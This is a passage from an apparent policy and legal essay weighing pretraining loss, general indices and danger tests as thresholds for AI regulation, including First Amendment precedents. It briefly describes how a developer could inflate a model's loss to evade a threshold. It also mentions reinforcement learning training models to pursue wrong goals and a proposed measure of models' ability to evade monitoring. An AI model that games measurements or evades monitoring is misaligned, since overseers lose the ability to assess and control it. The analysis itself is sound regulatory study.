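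A subtler version would be harder to notice. Take a model with a loss of 0.70, and suppose its developer trains it to give a probability of e^−20 to a dispensable symbol that makes up 1% of the test. Its loss rises to

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.89

That is close to the loss of GPT-4o, a much weaker model from 2024. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. A small developer can afford the test but may not be able to afford such an audit.

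### Kaplan's objections to loss

Anthropic's Kaplan replied to Pachocki on December 4. Kaplan called the proposal valuable and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Kaplan's strongest objection is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and adds two invented thresholds to show the consequences for a scope clause.

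| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Covered if loss is 0.88 or lower? | Covered if score is 140 or higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 | Yes | No |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | No | Yes |

The loss threshold covers GPT-4.5 and misses the two more capable reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A regulator could therefore cover a model because its loss is low, but could not treat a high loss as proof that a model is weak.

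Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, he thinks a developer could make a model's loss worse at almost no cost without weakening the model.

The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of training models to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's further warning that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

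This last objection is weaker against a scope clause than against the voluntary limit that Pachocki proposed. A developer that passed his limit would have to stop, but one that passed a legal threshold would only take on duties. A developer might still pretrain slightly less and use more reinforcement learning to avoid those duties, but it would gain less than it would by avoiding a stop.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability measure resembles the Epoch index, and the monitoring measure is a test for a specific danger.

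### Capability tests and the First Amendment

In the United States, a capability test could be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a compute threshold. If courts treat training or releasing a model as speech, they will ask whether the law depends on content, and they are more likely to conclude that it does if it tests for a named danger than if it counts operations.

The state's best precedent is probably *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. The judges accepted that computer code can be speech but treated the law behind the order as content-neutral, because it targeted what the program made a computer do, not what it told a reader. A state could defend a hacking test in the same way, because the test measures whether the model can break into a computer, regardless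 of what it writes along the way.

That argument is weaker for biological weapons, because the harm comes from information the model gives a person. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), human rights advocates wanted to teach two banned organizations how to use international law. The government argued that its ban on supporting terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Supreme Court held that the ban, as applied to these advocates, depended on what they said, because it barred them from teaching the groups a "specific skill". A challenger could make the same argument about a law that covers only models able to teach dangerous biology.

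The state might try to avoid the problem by measuring results. Under the Frontier Model Forum's kind of test, an official counts how many novices finish the task and never has to read the model's answers. But the novices do better because of the information in those answers. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), which concerned protest signs near embassies, the Court refused to treat a law as neutral when the government was concerned with how an audience would react to the message. A court could well see the novices' success as this kind of reaction.

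A hacking test therefore has a good chance of counting as content-neutral, but a test of weapons advice probably doesn't. The weapons test could still survive. The Court upheld the ban in *Holder* under a more demanding standard than intermediate scrutiny, and preventing mass deaths is as strong an interest as a state can have. Naming the danger also helps the state show that its law is narrowly tailored, because the law then doesn't cover other models.

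A general index would be safer on its face, since it singles out no topic. After *City of Austin*, the need to read the answers is unlikely to be enough to make the law content-based, even if a challenger points out that someone has to grade them and that correct chemistry scores higher than nonsense. The choice of benchmarks could cause more trouble, because an agency that filled the index with virology questions would turn a general test into a test of one subject. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring a broad mix of subjects and having the agency publish how it weights the benchmarks.

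Among capability measures, pretraining loss comes closest to being as neutral as an operation count. Software calculates it from the probabilities a model assigns to a test text, so nobody has to decide whether an answer is right or dangerous. Someone still has to choose the text, but a varied sample would favor no topic.

However, even a content-neutral law has to survive intermediate scrutiny. A challenger could use Kaplan's comparison to show that a loss threshold covers GPT-4.5 and misses o3. This makes a loss threshold the hardest of the three measures to defend as a way of finding dangerous models, even though it raises the fewest questions about content. An index is a reasonable compromise, especially if a high score leads first to more testing.

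An American legislature should also hesitate before copying Annex XIII. Its reference to biological sequences distinguishes models by subject matter, and its unweighted list of criteria leaves officials a great deal of discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a mayor decide, with few standards, who could put newspaper racks on public property. The Court feared that officials could use such power to punish views they disliked. If releasing a model is speech, a company could make the same argument against an agency that may designate any chatbot it considers important enough. Numerical criteria, written reasons and quick court review would strengthen the state's defense.

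### What a law misses without a capability test

A law that relies on compute alone leaves out several kinds of capable model. The table shows which measures would probably bring them under the law, assuming each model falls below the compute threshold.

| Model below the compute threshold | Test for a named danger | General index | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with very efficient pretraining | If it has the skill | Yes | Yes |
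| Smaller model with extensive reinforcement learning | If it has the skill | Yes | Probably not |
| Student trained on a stronger model's answers | If it has the skill | If broadly capable | Probably not |
| Open model fine-tuned for one dangerous task | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Specialized biology model | Yes | No | No |

A capability test also avoids the hardest problems of counting training compute for distilled and fine-tuned models. A regulator that tests a distilled model doesn't need to know which model was its teacher, how many operations the teacher's training took or whether the student's developer had permission to use the teacher.

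A legislature could keep the cost down by having the regulator test in stages. The regulator would first calculate an index score for notable models, using public access. It would then pay for a danger test if the score was high, if the developer had trained the model for a sensitive field such as biology, or if someone reported a serious incident. A startup with an ordinary chatbot would only have to give the regulator access on request and would never have to commission an evaluation.

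A capability test would still cover some models too late. A regulator that designates an open-weight model after release can't recall copies already downloaded, and it can't retroactively require the developer to protect the weights during training. Of the measures discussed here, only compute and pretraining loss could trigger duties before a model is finished, so a law that added a capability test would still need one of them for those early duties.
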